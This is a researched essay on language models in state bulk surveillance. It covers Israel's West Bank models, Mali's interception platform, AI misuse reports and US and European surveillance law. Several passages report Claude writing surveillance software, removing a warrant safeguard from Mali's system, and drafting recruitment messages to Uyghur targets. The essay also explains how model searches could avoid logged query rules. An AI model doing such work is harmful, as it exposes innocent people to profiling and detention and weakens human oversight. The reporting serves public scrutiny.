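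Training a model gives an agency a new reason to keep conversations that have no intelligence value. A source gave the example of someone phoning a friend to say he is waiting outside the school. An analyst would discard that call, but it can help train a model on how people in that town talk. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch objected that the conversations of people under no suspicion were being used to build a tool that could later cast suspicion on others. The usual defence of bulk storage, that an agency may need to look someone up later, does not cover this use.

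Ori Goshen, the head of AI21 Labs, expected officers to ask such a model whether two people had ever met. He warned that its answers often make no sense. An officer could check a reported meeting by listening to the call it was based on, but would have no call to check if the model found no meeting.

The unit was still training the model in the second half of 2024, and +972 Magazine could not establish whether anyone had begun to use it. Nobody has published a test of its accuracy.

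+972 Magazine reported that smaller language models were already in daily use, sorting intercepted material, transcribing spoken Arabic and translating it into Hebrew, and making it searchable by keyword. Two sources said the army used them to find Palestinians who had expressed anger at the occupation or a wish to attack soldiers or settlers. Another source described a model that searched for words indicating "troublemaking", and said the army had used language models to predict who might throw stones during a raid. Commanders in the West Bank could read the Hebrew translations instead of waiting for the unit's linguists, and could pick people to arrest from growing lists.

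Sources said that arrests had become much more frequent as a result, but the article gives no count. Even with a count, it would be hard to separate the software's effect from that of the war, which brought more raids and looser rules at about the same time. The sources were more concerned about the scale of the arrests than about the models' accuracy. Military rules let the army hold a Palestinian without charge for six months at a time, on evidence it does not disclose, and sources said that vague suspicion was often sufficient.

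An invented West Bank town of 50,000 adults shows why accuracy may matter so little. If a program correctly flagged 22,500 of them for saying something angry about the occupation on the phone, nearly all its flags would be right because anger is so common there, as with the invented country's private critics. One source said that a commander may just want 100 arrests a month. At that rate, the list would last nearly 19 years. The program would identify angry people accurately but give almost no indication of who was planning an attack.

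The army did not answer the reporters' specific questions, but said that professionals oversee a rigorous process to make the intelligence as accurate as possible. As with Lavender, the system that reportedly marked people in Gaza for bombing, outsiders cannot test either side's account. The unit was also spying on civilians with no link to armed groups before it had the software. More than a decade earlier, former soldiers from the unit had testified that they collected details of people's debts, illnesses and sexuality to use for blackmail.

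### Mali's interception platform

The other well-documented case of bulk interception came to light because the system's builder used a commercial AI service. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company found among its users and shut down. One user, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, had Claude write most of the software for Lakana 360, a platform built for Mali's state intelligence service.

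The platform collects call records, text messages and voice calls from all three of the country's mobile operators, covering about 25 million SIM cards. When an officer enters a phone number, a language model writes a dossier on whoever uses it. The consultant also had Claude remove the step that required a warrant for this, and set the system to keep the data indefinitely. Other features recognise a voice when it is used on another SIM card, match people against the national biometric register, raise alerts when listed people enter a marked area, flag people who use encryption, and infer secret meetings.

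Claude wrote the platform's code but did not read the intercepts. The finished platform runs on computers in Mali, using a model installed there, so banning the consultant's account stopped his design work but did not affect the platform.

The dossiers are a form of lookup, and their accuracy depends mainly on whether the records attached to a number belong to the right person. If a language model received two people's records as one person's, it would write a fluent but false biography. Searching every SIM card for something suspicious is harder to do well. If one user in twenty had an encrypted app or a VPN, the encryption flag would list 1.25 million people, nearly all of them with ordinary reasons for using one.

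Anthropic's account does not include the platform's error rates, the number of dossiers, the model that writes them, or any arrests based on them. Anthropic could see what the consultant asked Claude to build, which is good evidence of the design but weaker evidence of what works in Bamako. A feature in the code can still fail on real calls, particularly in Mali, where people speak many languages for which little transcribed speech exists. Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented Malian security services abducting and detaining opposition figures and journalists, so the client would have obvious uses for a dossier on any phone number.

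### Officials and contractors who used Claude

The remaining cases in Anthropic's report involve less data, much of it already public. The table lists the main ones between January and July 2026. The descriptions of the users are Anthropic's judgements based on their activity, and nobody in the table has publicly confirmed them.

| User | Material | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| Probable contractor for Chinese state security | Messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels | Turned them into records and profiles of people who might inform on Uyghurs in Syria |
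| Chinese religious affairs intelligence desk | Social media and documents in several languages | Filled in dossiers on Catholic cardinals, Taiwanese Presbyterians, Tibetan Buddhists and Falun Gong members |
| Chinese city's cyber police unit | Online posts and a government surveillance database | Ran daily monitoring and wrote reports for supervisors |
| Local Chinese state security bureau | Websites of human rights and exile groups | Wrote daily briefings and profiles of activists |
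| Probable contractor for Chinese officials | 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day | Scored each for political sensitivity and wrote briefings |
| Iranian security unit | 155,216 tweets | Analysed who was connected to whom and named 39 opposition accounts |
| S2T, a commercial surveillance company | Social media posts in batches of about 25 | Guessed each author's location, social group and politics |

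The WhatsApp case comes closest to bulk collection. WhatsApp encrypts its groups end to end, so whoever copied the messages had to belong to the groups or control a member's phone. The contractor copied them with other tools and gave the text to Claude, which picked out people who were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned. It also noted who had relatives in Xinjiang, because Chinese police can put pressure on those relatives. The contractor, who knew no Arabic, then used Claude to talk with targets in Syrian dialect over several days and offer them money for reports on Uyghur military units. Anthropic does not report whether anyone accepted. It thinks, with low confidence, that the user was a contractor rather than an officer.

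In other cases, software saved labour on tasks that a few people could have done. One clerk could read thirty news articles a day. At five seconds each, one person could read the 155,216 tweets in 27 eight-hour shifts. A small model could read them for less than a dollar, but the Iranian unit could have done the job without artificial intelligence. Part of the unit's analysis concerned links between accounts, which ordinary software can count.

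The religious affairs desk would be a better example of a change in scale. Anthropic reports that a unit with many teams of analysts had shrunk to a single office that produced thousands of investigations a month. If ten people produced 3,000 a month, each would finish about 14 a working day, or one every 35 minutes. That is enough time to collect someone's birth date, posts and travel, but not to check whether the posts belonged to the right person. Anthropic does not say how many people work in the office or who read the results.

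One Iranian organisation claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a single year, about 25 per working day, or one Iranian in 14,000. It and a second unit in the city of Qom fed a central system called Arman. Each person's file there listed their beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and had a tab for action to take. The Qom unit used Claude to write a browser add-on that posed as a prayer-times tool and collected the identities of social media users. Another Iranian user had Claude design parts of a system to combine number-plate readers with equipment that picks up the identifiers of nearby phones. If a phone repeatedly passes the same cameras as a car, its owner may be the driver.

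S2T's product was still a pilot when Anthropic banned the account in June 2026. The Israeli-Singaporean company's customers appeared to be in the Gulf. In 2023 the journalists' network Forbidden Stories had described a similar S2T product, based on a brochure in leaked Colombian military files. The similarity suggests that the company was really trying to build what the brochure described. Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had used the later stages, in which fake accounts would enter private chat groups, on real people. The model attached a confidence rating to each guess about a person's politics, but nobody appears to have tested whether those ratings were reliable.

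### Chinese police and their language models

Some of the Chinese bureaus' announcements that they had adopted DeepSeek may have been marketing, but Anthropic has evidence of what officers in the cyber police unit actually did. They built a monitoring program with Claude, connected it to a government database and distributed its reports every day. They used Claude even though Anthropic, an American company, does not offer it in China and some of their work would pass through the company's computers. The local systems may have done less than the announcements implied, or the officers may have just preferred Claude for writing code.

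Anthropic linked the unit's activity to two other users. A student at a police academy had Claude write guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", which could mean stopping people from delivering petitions, summoning them for questioning or monitoring their movements. Anthropic does not know whether police acted against any of the ten. The state security bureau asked for the assembly point and route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. It also wrote a manual of its procedure so that colleagues could produce the same briefings. The manual is some of the strongest evidence that language models have become part of ordinary office routine, because it suggests the bureau expected to keep using the procedure.

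OpenAI has reported similar cases. In February 2025 it described users, apparently in China, who had ChatGPT debug code and write sales pitches for a tool that monitored social media posts about protests in Western countries. According to the pitches, the tool sent reports to Chinese security services, but OpenAI could not confirm this. The tool seemed to run on a version of Meta's open model Llama. In October 2025 OpenAI described a user who wanted help with a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records to warn of travel by Uyghurs. In these cases ChatGPT helped with code and paperwork, and any surveillance took place outside ChatGPT.

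The travel system would be the most significant of these if anyone built it, because it would sort a whole population's records in advance instead of writing about people officials already disliked. However, a proposal is evidence only that someone thought a police force might buy the system.

### What American and British agencies have disclosed

The NSA's cybersecurity chief said in September 2026 that AI can speed up analysis that takes days or weeks (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA looks to AI to help analysts sift through vast data troves*). Much of the data used by the agency's cybersecurity staff, who protect computer networks, concerns attacks on those networks. Any gain might not extend to the agency's intercepted conversations, because speech is harder to process than log files and plots are harder to recognise than network intrusions.

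Other official statements are equally general. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published by the campaign group Privacy International in November 2026, quotes the heads of the CIA and MI6 as saying in 2024 that their agencies used AI to summarise, suggest ideas and find important information in large amounts of data. The CIA has built a chatbot for public information, and British agencies are developing their own language models, according to +972 Magazine. GCHQ had already argued for adopting AI in its 2021 public paper, *Pioneering a New National Security*.

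Privacy International concluded that British agencies are probably using AI to summarise and translate material, judge people's feelings from what they write, map relationships, predict movements and identify targets. It acknowledges that it relied on limited public information and on assumptions drawn from what other countries do and what the tools can do. Its list is therefore a reasonable guess about what the agencies would want, and it would be surprising if they used AI for none of these purposes, but it is not evidence that GCHQ has run a language model over its bulk intercepts.

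The spending described here is consistent with heavy use of language models on bulk data but doesn't prove it. The British government hired Amazon in 2021 to host data for its intelligence agencies. In 2025 it gave its national security investment fund another £330 million over four years, some of which may go to AI. The United States has set aside money for AI chips and data centres for its spy agencies. An agency would need all of this to process bulk data with language models, but it would need much the same for email, coding and translating documents.

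In early 2025, American immigration authorities reportedly used AI to review foreign students' social media accounts for grounds to cancel their visas, in a programme called "Catch and Revoke". Privacy International describes this as part of a wider effort to collect more data on migrants. Most of the posts were public, and visa cancellations receive far less scrutiny than criminal convictions. It is not known how the software selected people or how many it selected wrongly.

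Former British and American officials told +972 Magazine that Israel was taking greater risks than their own countries in adding AI to intelligence analysis. If so, the British and American governments may have said little about such work partly because they have been cautious in adopting AI, and not only because of secrecy. The American military has gone further than the NSA says the agency has, since Project Maven includes a language model that searches intelligence reports. The military's dispute with Anthropic was about which uses of Claude a contract should allow, and neither side disclosed an existing programme to analyse Americans' communications.

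### Why accuracy figures are missing

Outsiders know how well GCHQ's speech recogniser worked in 2009 and how many innocent phones SKYNET flagged in 2012 because Snowden leaked internal engineering papers. No comparable paper has emerged about any agency's use of a large language model. Sources for today's cases each see only part of the process. An AI company sees what a customer types and the model's output, but not the arrest or failed recruitment that follows. An intelligence officer who talks to a reporter may know who was arrested but not how often the software was wrong. Microsoft's accounts show only how much data a cloud storage customer keeps and how much it is billed.

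AI companies also see an unrepresentative set of governments. An agency with its own engineers and computers does not need Claude, and would not want a foreign company reading its prompts. The users in Anthropic's cases were mostly small offices, contractors and one consultant, who wanted help with code and writing. That may be why most documented cases involve writing code and reports, while bulk interception appears mainly in Israel, whose programme became public through leaks, and in Mali. Anthropic also says it chose its most notable cases, so they are a poor guide to how common such work is.

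Several of the people describing these systems had reasons to exaggerate. The Israeli officer who said his team had sought all the Arabic data the state had ever held was speaking at a technology conference. Contractors write proposals to win contracts. Anthropic's report presents the company as vigilant, though it also describes failures of the company's safeguards, which a pure advertisement would have left out.

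Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* that AI makes surveillance cheaper and more efficient but has not fundamentally changed whom governments watch. This fits the known targets, since Uyghurs, Falun Gong members and Iranian exiles were all under surveillance long before language models existed. Cheaper surveillance can still reach people whom an agency previously ignored, as the growing lists in the West Bank suggest. Klein also said that some users switched to open models after Anthropic made Claude harder to misuse. Anthropic can't see what governments do with models they run themselves, so its future reports will miss those users and whatever Mali's platform does next.

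## Rules written for human readers

American surveillance rules took shape when an agency could learn little from a conversation until an employee listened to it. Many of them therefore apply when a person opens a record, searches for it or passes it on. Software that analyses every record first can do much of that employee's work without triggering these rules.

### When data counts as collected

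From 1982 to 2016 the US Defense Department, which includes the NSA, followed a regulation called DoD 5240.1-R. Under this regulation, an intelligence unit had "collected" information only when an employee received it for use on official duties, and electronic data counted as collected only after processing had made it intelligible. An agency that copied the invented country's 15 million daily calls onto its own disks could therefore argue that it had collected none of them. Transcribing every call would weaken that argument, because transcripts are intelligible, but the agency could still argue that no employee had received the transcripts for use.

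Few people outside government knew that officials used the word this way. At a Senate hearing in March 2013, Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data at all on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, "not wittingly". Snowden's leaks revealed the phone-records programme three months later. Clapper then told NBC News that, to him, collecting Americans' data meant taking a book off the library shelf and opening it. He later apologised and called his answer clearly erroneous.

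The department replaced the regulation in August 2016. Under the new manual, information counts as collected when a unit receives it, even if the unit does not keep it. The definition excludes data that only passes momentarily through a computer system, so a filter can still examine traffic without "collecting" what it discards.

### Posner's argument and the replies

Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, defended machine processing in the *Washington Post* in December 2005. Days earlier, the *New York Times* had revealed that the NSA was monitoring some Americans' international calls and emails without warrants. Posner wrote that "machine collection and processing of data cannot, as such, invade privacy", because a computer is not a sentient being. He added that computers protect privacy by sifting the data for names and numbers of possible intelligence value, which keeps any officer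 from reading most of it.

The legal scholar Daniel Solove replied to Posner in a 2007 article on the claim that people with nothing to hide have nothing to fear. He argued that Posner had treated privacy as only a matter of somebody learning a secret. An agency can also harm people by combining facts that were harmless separately, or by making decisions from a file that they cannot see or correct. These harms can occur without anyone reading the file. If software freezes a man's bank account because of a pattern in his calls, he suffers the same loss as if an officer had listened to them.

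In a 2014 essay, Schneier compared being watched by a computer with being watched by a dog. People don't mind undressing in front of a dog because it won't remember the details and can't tell anyone, whereas a computer can store the details and pass them on.

What a machine keeps and who can read it matter more than whether the machine is sentient. Posner's argument therefore works best for the kind of software he described, which checks each message against a list and discards those that don't match. If a filter deletes a message and keeps no record of it, the sender has lost very little. The argument works much less well for a language model that writes a note on every call, because an officer can read the note in seconds and learn about the conversation without playing the recording.

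### When a filter reduces exposure

The other half of Posner's argument, that automatic sifting reduces the number of private conversations people hear, depends on what the agency did before. Suppose the invented country's agency has 2,000 listeners who pick calls at random and hear 150,000 a day. If the agency replaced the listeners with a program that flagged one call in 10,000, its staff would hear 1,500 a day, 99 per cent fewer. But if the agency had previously listened only to its 10,000 suspects, adding the same program would expose another half a million calls a year to its staff, nearly all of them between innocent people.

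Engineers can also build protections into the software, as Binney's group did by encrypting Americans' data in THINTHREAD. The software could black out names, or withhold a transcript until two programs had both flagged it as important. These designs protect people only if the agency cannot easily switch them off. Mali's consultant had Claude remove a warrant step from that country's platform.

American courts have accepted a version of the filtering argument for trained dogs. In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), the Supreme Court allowed police to walk a drug dog around a stopped car without suspicion, because the sniff reveals only contraband, which nobody has a right to possess. Hash matching is similar, since it reveals only whether a file matches a known illegal image. Even so, federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether police need a warrant to open a file that software has matched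 but no person has viewed. The Ninth Circuit required one in 2021, after the Sixth Circuit had ruled in 2020 that none was needed. A program that looks for plotters is much less like a drug dog, because most of the people it flags have done nothing illegal and somebody has to read their messages to find that out.

### The Big Brother Watch judgment

The European Court of Human Rights rejected the idea that surveillance begins when a person looks. Big Brother Watch and other campaigners had challenged GCHQ's bulk interception after Snowden's leaks, and the court's Grand Chamber ruled on the case in May 2021. The judges treated bulk interception as a process with four stages:

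1. The agency intercepts communications and stores them for the first time.
2. It applies selectors to the stored material, mostly by automatic means.
3. Analysts examine what the selectors have picked out.
4. The agency keeps the results, uses them and shares them.

The judges held that the right to private life applies at every stage and that the intrusion grows with each one. Intercepting a message and immediately discarding it is not a particularly significant intrusion. Storing it is already an interference, even in a coded form that people can read only with a computer. People need the strongest safeguards at the last stage, when an analyst examines what a particular person said or did.

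The court accepted that states may intercept in bulk, but found three faults in the British system. A minister approved the warrants, with no independent body involved. The applications did not specify the categories of selectors. Analysts could also use a selector linked to an identifiable person without prior approval inside the agency. Parliament had by then replaced the law, and a judge must now also approve each bulk warrant.

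A language model that read every stored call would fit awkwardly into these stages. It would run automatically, like the selectors in the second stage, but do the work the judges expected of analysts in the third. The court reasoned that intrusion grows with how much the agency learns about a person, which suggests that such a system would need strong safeguards. The court's specific safeguards would help less, because an official can approve a list of phone numbers in advance, but an analyst could ask the model who is angry with the government without using a selector linked to anyone.

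### Retention, masking and queries

When the NSA monitors foreigners, it also stores their calls and emails with Americans. Minimisation rules limit how long agencies may keep this material, whom they may identify in reports, and how they may search it. In 2026 Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal advocacy group, argued in Just Security that language models weaken all three limits.

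Agencies must delete most information about Americans after five years. They can keep it longer if a senior official determines in writing that it serves an authorised foreign intelligence need. Faiza Patel argues that a shortage of staff used to limit such exceptions, because somebody had to read the material and write the justification. A model can do both in bulk. If a model were used to justify keeping 1 per cent of the invented country's calls, it would write 150,000 justifications a day, and officials would need more than 300 shifts to check them at a minute each. Analysts may also keep more in the hope that a model will later find a connection they missed.

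An agency could instead use a model to find irrelevant calls and delete them early, but an analyst risks more blame for deleting something important than for keeping something useless. Deleting a recording on time also achieves little if a summary of it stays on file.

Finished reports replace an American's name with a label such as "USP1". A reader who wants the name must ask the agency that wrote the report, which decides whether the reader needs it and logs the decision. If a report describes USP1 as a heart surgeon in Ohio who runs a charity in Aleppo, a model could probably work out who that is, as models have done with anonymous online accounts. An analyst could then learn the name without making a request or leaving an obvious record. An analyst could already do this with a search engine, one report at a time, but a model could do it for every report in a folder.

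Machine learning most threatens the limits on queries, because they apply when an analyst types an American's name, email address or other identifier. Each such term goes into a log, which auditors can check. A search by meaning leaves no such term to log. The FBI's published count covers only logged terms. It fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The drop probably reflects tighter approval rules, which Congress wrote into law in 2024. But if analysts moved to searching by meaning, the count could keep falling while they read more of Americans' messages.

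A rule could apply to what the software returns instead of what the analyst types. The system would require approval before showing an analyst an American's message, and would log every American whose message it showed. It would have to recognise Americans reliably, which is hard when a message carries no name or location.

Faiza Patel describes what models could do but gives no documented case of an agency using one to get around these rules. Her pessimism is based on what happened before language models. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which oversees the programme, found the FBI's violations of the search rules "persistent and widespread". Agents had looked up political donors and people arrested at protests. If the court has considered AI, its analysis is still classified.

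The rules are weakest under Executive Order 12333, which governs much of the spying that American agencies do abroad. The order allows them to collect data in bulk, without a target. Under the SOMALGET programme, the NSA recorded nearly every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept each one for 30 days. No court supervises this collection, and each agency's rules come from the executive branch alone. The FBI has no specific rules for searching the data for information about Americans, only a general requirement that its work serve a valid purpose.

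### Section 702 after June 2026

Section 702, the law behind the larger public dispute, expired on 12 June 2026. It had let the NSA target foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each person. Some lawmakers had objected to a nomination for a senior intelligence post, and others wanted reforms before renewing the law.

Collection has continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that orders already in force remain valid until they expire and that companies must keep complying with them. In March 2026, the surveillance court reportedly approved the programme for one year. Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026) gives the last day of collection as 17 March 2027.

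After that, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The programme had 349,823 targets in 2025. Many of them might not meet that standard, and the government could not write applications for more than a small fraction of the rest. In June two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary, which would move the surveillance further from the courts.

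In November the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the CIA director asked Congress to restore the law, warning that delay would put lives at risk. The government has said that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on the programme. Like GCHQ's similar figure, this one measures reliance, and the oversight board's favourable review in 2014 is better evidence of the programme's value.

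Supporters hoped to add the renewal to the annual defence bill before a new Congress takes office in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) described senior Democrats on the intelligence committees as helping them. More than 25 civil society groups opposed the plan. Wyden and other critics want agencies to get a warrant before searching the data for information about Americans. Negotiators had not reached agreement by 18 November, and the law was still lapsed in early December.

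Whether a warrant requirement covers searches made with language models will depend on its wording. The Congressional Research Service describes one option as a warrant for queries that use "U.S. person terms". An analyst who searched by meaning would not use any such terms. The civil society groups asked for a court order before anyone searches Americans' private communications, which could cover searches by term and by meaning but, like the first option, would not protect foreigners.

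### Data the government buys

An agency that buys data avoids most of these rules. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week of someone's location records, because together they reveal so much about that person's life. In June 2026 the court extended this reasoning to shorter periods in *Chatrie v. United States*. According to Just Security, agencies maintain that these decisions apply only when the government compels a company to hand over records, not when it buys them.

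The law has some basis for treating purchased records differently from records obtained by court order, since a company can refuse to sell but must obey an order. But the people in the records have no more say when the records are sold than when they are seized. The court in *Carpenter* was concerned with what the records reveal, which is the same whether or not the government paid for them.

A 2024 policy framework calls for extra protection of "sensitive" purchased data. Each agency decides for itself whether a dataset holds a "substantial" amount of Americans' personal information or shows their patterns of life, and which safeguards to apply. The framework does not address language models. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to ban agencies from buying some data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, but the Senate did not take it up. Similar bills are pending.

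US rules for national security AI have become looser. On 5 June 2026 the Trump administration withdrew a 2024 memorandum by President Biden and the safeguards that went with it. The replacement requires agencies to respect civil liberties and the law but does not explain how. A more detailed framework was due in September.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The question of what existing law covers became a contract dispute in 2025. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude and had no technical means to enforce the limits.

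That autumn the Pentagon told the company to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave it three days to agree. He said that if Anthropic refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use emergency powers to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the label.

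Amodei argued that AI had changed surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address". He warned that models could combine scattered records that the government can already buy without a warrant. Anthropic also argued that Claude might gather more about Americans than its user intended.

Compiling files on people by hand takes a lot of labour, which limits how many a state can keep. During the Vietnam War, according to Just Security, the US Army had about 1,500 agents watching civil rights and anti-war groups and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. Software that writes profiles on request would remove that limit.

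Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reports that the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in the mass surveillance of Americans that Anthropic feared, which was already illegal. Officials also objected to a supplier deciding what the armed forces could do. Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable, but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations.

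The objection about control is reasonable, since an officer should not have to wonder during an operation whether a company's lawyers would approve. The claim that existing law is enough is weaker. Just Security points out that the government does not count buying Americans' data, or collecting Americans' messages while monitoring foreigners, as mass domestic surveillance. Both sides could therefore agree to ban "mass domestic surveillance" and still disagree about whether a model may build profiles from purchased location data.

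OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon at the height of the dispute. It accepted lawful uses in general, and after criticism it published amended terms in March 2026. These barred intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, which the department understood to include deliberate tracking with commercially bought personal data. The clause restricts the use of purchased data more than the law does, as agencies read it. But the words "intentional" and "deliberate" seem to leave out Americans' messages that the NSA acquires while targeting foreigners, and outsiders cannot check how the Pentagon applies the clause. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with OpenAI and seven other companies to put AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use".

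Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On 27 August the federal court in California ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism, denied it due process, and gone beyond what the law on supply-chain risks allows. The court found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access Claude after delivering it, so the company could not have sabotaged it in use. It noted that on 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, a senior Pentagon official had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

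On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority also found that Hegseth had stayed within the Constitution, so the two courts disagreed on the constitutional question as well as the statutes. Both cases concerned how the government may treat a supplier, and neither court decided whether agencies may use a language model to analyse data they already hold on Americans.

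On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.
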